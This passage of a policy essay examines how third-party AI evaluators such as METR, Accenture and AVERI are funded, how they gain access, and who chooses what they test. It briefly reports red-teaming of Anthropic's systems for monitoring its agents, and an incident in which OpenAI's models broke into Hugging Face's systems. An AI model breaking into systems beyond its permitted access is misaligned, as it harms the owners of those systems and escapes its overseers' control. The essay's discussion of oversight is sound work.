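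Even so, merger law would not address most gaps in what vendors test. If Promptfoo never adds a general test for sycophancy, no developer gains an advantage over another, but users of every developer's chatbots are harmed. A regulator could object if a merger removed a company that competed by offering broader tests, but it would need evidence of that competition. Regulators may also miss small purchases, because companies often have to notify them only of larger ones.

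### Who chooses the questions in AI evaluations

Developers and evaluators tried several new arrangements in 2026. The table compares three of them with a proposal by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluator | Who chooses the questions |
|---|---|---|
| METR inside Anthropic | Donors, with free model use from Anthropic | METR, partly by reviewing Anthropic's own risk reports |
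| Accenture inside Anthropic | Anthropic | The two companies have announced only broad subjects |
| AVERI's test of a Google model | AVERI, which refuses cash from leading developers | AVERI, using prompts written for MLCommons |
| Proposed pooled fund | Developers, through compulsory fees | Legislators and standards bodies, then the evaluator in detail |

Some evaluators have agreed on rules for their own independence. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues commend its guidance that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it. Several of the people who wrote AEF-1 worked for evaluators such as METR, Transluce and AVERI, so the profession largely wrote its own rules. A ban on owning shares removes one reason to give a company a good score, but an evaluator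 without shares may still examine only what the company wants examined.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of just checking the ones a company has selected. They also propose standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Their list of risks includes "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI, so an audit of this kind would have more scope to examine sycophancy than one limited to catastrophic risks.

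### METR's access to Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* traces the practice to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR had six evaluators at the company by October.

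In its largest project, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data. METR took no payment. The speed of research matters for judging whether people can keep control of AI, but it is not an alignment property. An evaluator with similar access could study honesty or flattery.

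METR has also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models available in mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is encouraging evidence of independence on a question that Anthropic had chosen to cover, though a review that follows the headings of a company's report is less likely to find a subject the company overlooked.

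Evaluators that AI companies don't pay still need those companies to grant them access, and this need can influence their work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies and that this affected the design of the pilot, which offered companies a "silent exit option".

In one case, an agreement with a developer left out an important alignment question. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to MINT Research, the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training and how OpenAI could address it. The limit may have been practical, since the investigators had only six days on site. Either way, outsiders did not learn how training had led to the behaviour.

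### Disputes over publication

Anthropic's control over publication has changed but remains considerable. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under earlier terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Under the newer terms, Anthropic can remove any non-public information, and METR can disclose the removal and whether the findings depended on what was removed.

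METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see roughly where the gaps are.

A committee of the British parliament then asked about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on December 4 that the company could not provide the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers advance. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". If Anthropic's worry is that rival developers will move faster, there is a safety argument for refusing as well as a commercial one, but the public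 has to trust both METR and Anthropic about what is missing.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a narrower right to redact than METR's current terms give Anthropic. The evaluator would keep editorial control, publish detailed reports at least every three months, and state whether a redaction affected the conclusions. METR's terms meet the last of these conditions, but they let Anthropic remove "any non-public information", which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator is there to see.

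Publication rules can influence which questions evaluators study, as well as what readers learn. An evaluator with limited staff has less reason to spend months on a question if the host can remove most of the evidence from the report. This is conjecture so far, and METR's willingness to publish a heavily redacted report is some evidence against it.

### Accenture as a paid evaluator

Accenture, a large consulting firm, has a much closer commercial relationship with Anthropic than METR does. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack models to find weaknesses, assess alignment and test safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025) says that each of its main lines of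 work could use about $5 million in 2026. If the investment goes ahead, the evaluator paid by a developer will have far more staff and equipment than the one that relies on donations.

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a separate deal under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude and Accenture would set up a business group around it. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, and it is hard to see how Accenture fully meets that standard.

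Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, found that Indian rating agencies gave higher ratings to companies that also bought other services from them. Those companies defaulted more often than others with the same rating, so their higher ratings did not simply reflect lower risk. Accenture's position differs from the agencies' because it sells services built on Anthropic's product, and there is no evidence that it has softened a finding.

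The partnership could still widen what gets measured. Accenture helps companies and governments use AI, so its staff see problems that a laboratory might not. If they turn those problems into tests, Anthropic may learn more about everyday failures, though mostly those at organisations that hire consultants.

### AVERI's test of a Google model

Another weakness is that evaluators usually have to show a developer their questions in order to ask them. AVERI's pilot with Google addressed this by using a protected computer. AVERI sent it encrypted prompts, Google sent it an encrypted model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and neither could see what the other had sent. AVERI then decrypted and graded the answers.

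MINT Research reports that the protection was limited because AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services verified that the protected computer was running the approved software. The encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, while the legal agreements and code reviews took far more effort. Google received a confidential report and the public got no safety score, so the pilot was more a test of the method than a source of information about Gemini.

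AVERI took no payment for the work. It does not accept money from leading AI companies or their executives, though it accepts free use of their models. AVERI could choose its questions without Google's approval, although it took them from AILuminate. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also ran an evaluation with Google and wrote its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. A public body can add questions that an international list would probably miss.

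### A compulsory pool

Miles Brundage, AVERI's director, has suggested a rule under which companies "can pay but not select" their auditors. Kalkar and colleagues describe such a system in detail. A law would require developers to pay sliding-scale fees into a common fund. Companies that use AI would also contribute as the system grew. An administrator independent of both developers and evaluators would assign the work.

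Evaluators would bid with a plan that named the question, the system version and the methods. A committee would check that bidders were competent before comparing prices, so that the cheapest bid did not automatically win. A company could object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but could not choose a replacement. The fund would pay for completed stages of work. Evaluators would get no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since either could bias them.

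This would only partly copy Gujarat's system of random assignment and central payment, because a committee would usually pick the evaluator on merit. The fund would also set money aside to repeat evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block the repeats. No AI developer has been through this system, so its effects are conjecture.

The proposal gives evaluators little freedom to choose which risks they examine. Legislators would decide which uses of AI need an evaluation, and a standards body would set the minimum requirements. Kalkar and colleagues want this division because an evaluator that chose its own risks could impose its own ideology. But an omission in the law would then affect every evaluator in the pool. Their best answer to such omissions is a separate budget for shared methods and new evaluators, which could pay for a test of a property that no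 current requirement covers.

Compulsory fees do not fully protect against industry influence. American drug companies pay the FDA fees that help fund its reviews of their products, and in return the agency agreed to review deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, although FDA staff disputed the analysis. AI companies that cannot choose their evaluator could still bargain over its deadlines, and short deadlines would favour ready-made tests.

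A more basic problem with voluntary pools is that they depend on companies to keep contributing. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on its platforms. The trust employs the board's members and protects them from dismissal by Meta, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that it depends on the company for more money. Developers that jointly chose their evaluators or agreed on what to test might also face problems under competition law.

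### What public and philanthropic funders leave out

Governments can pay for tests that no company wants, but their priorities change with politics. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called for NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risk. Both are cases of public authorities narrowing the scope of AI evaluation with no vendor involved. Some of these subjects are not alignment properties, but a minister could drop an alignment property just as easily.

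Public funders can also follow existing habits. The NIH is independent of the companies that sell biologists their tools, but Stoeger and colleagues found that it has concentrated its spending on genes that were already well known.

Donors usually give to advance a particular cause. METR's progress report describes a new line of work on whether advanced AI poses a significant near-term risk of escaping human control. A donor who shares that concern has good reason to fund METR, and the work has produced tests and investigations that customers would probably not have bought. Research on whether chatbots flatter users about personal matters, such as their marriages, would need a different donor. A few sources provide much of the outside funding for evaluations of advanced AI, so one donor's priorities can affect several evaluators.

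More funders would help only if they thought differently. Suppose that four funders each have an even chance of overlooking some property. If they decide independently, the chance that all four overlook it is

0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06

If they all follow the same advisers, it stays at 0.5. Kalkar and colleagues raise a concern about evaluators and developers sharing social circles. It applies equally to funders who recruit from those circles.

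Independent funding also cannot make up for the lack of an established method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who took part in the investigation at OpenAI, would rather see the evidence published than rely on an expert's private judgement. Publication would let people outside the usual circle of funders and evaluators notice questions that a study had left out.

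A funding pool could also reserve a share of its money for questions from patients, teachers or people who use chatbots for advice. An evaluator would decide only whether a question was testable.
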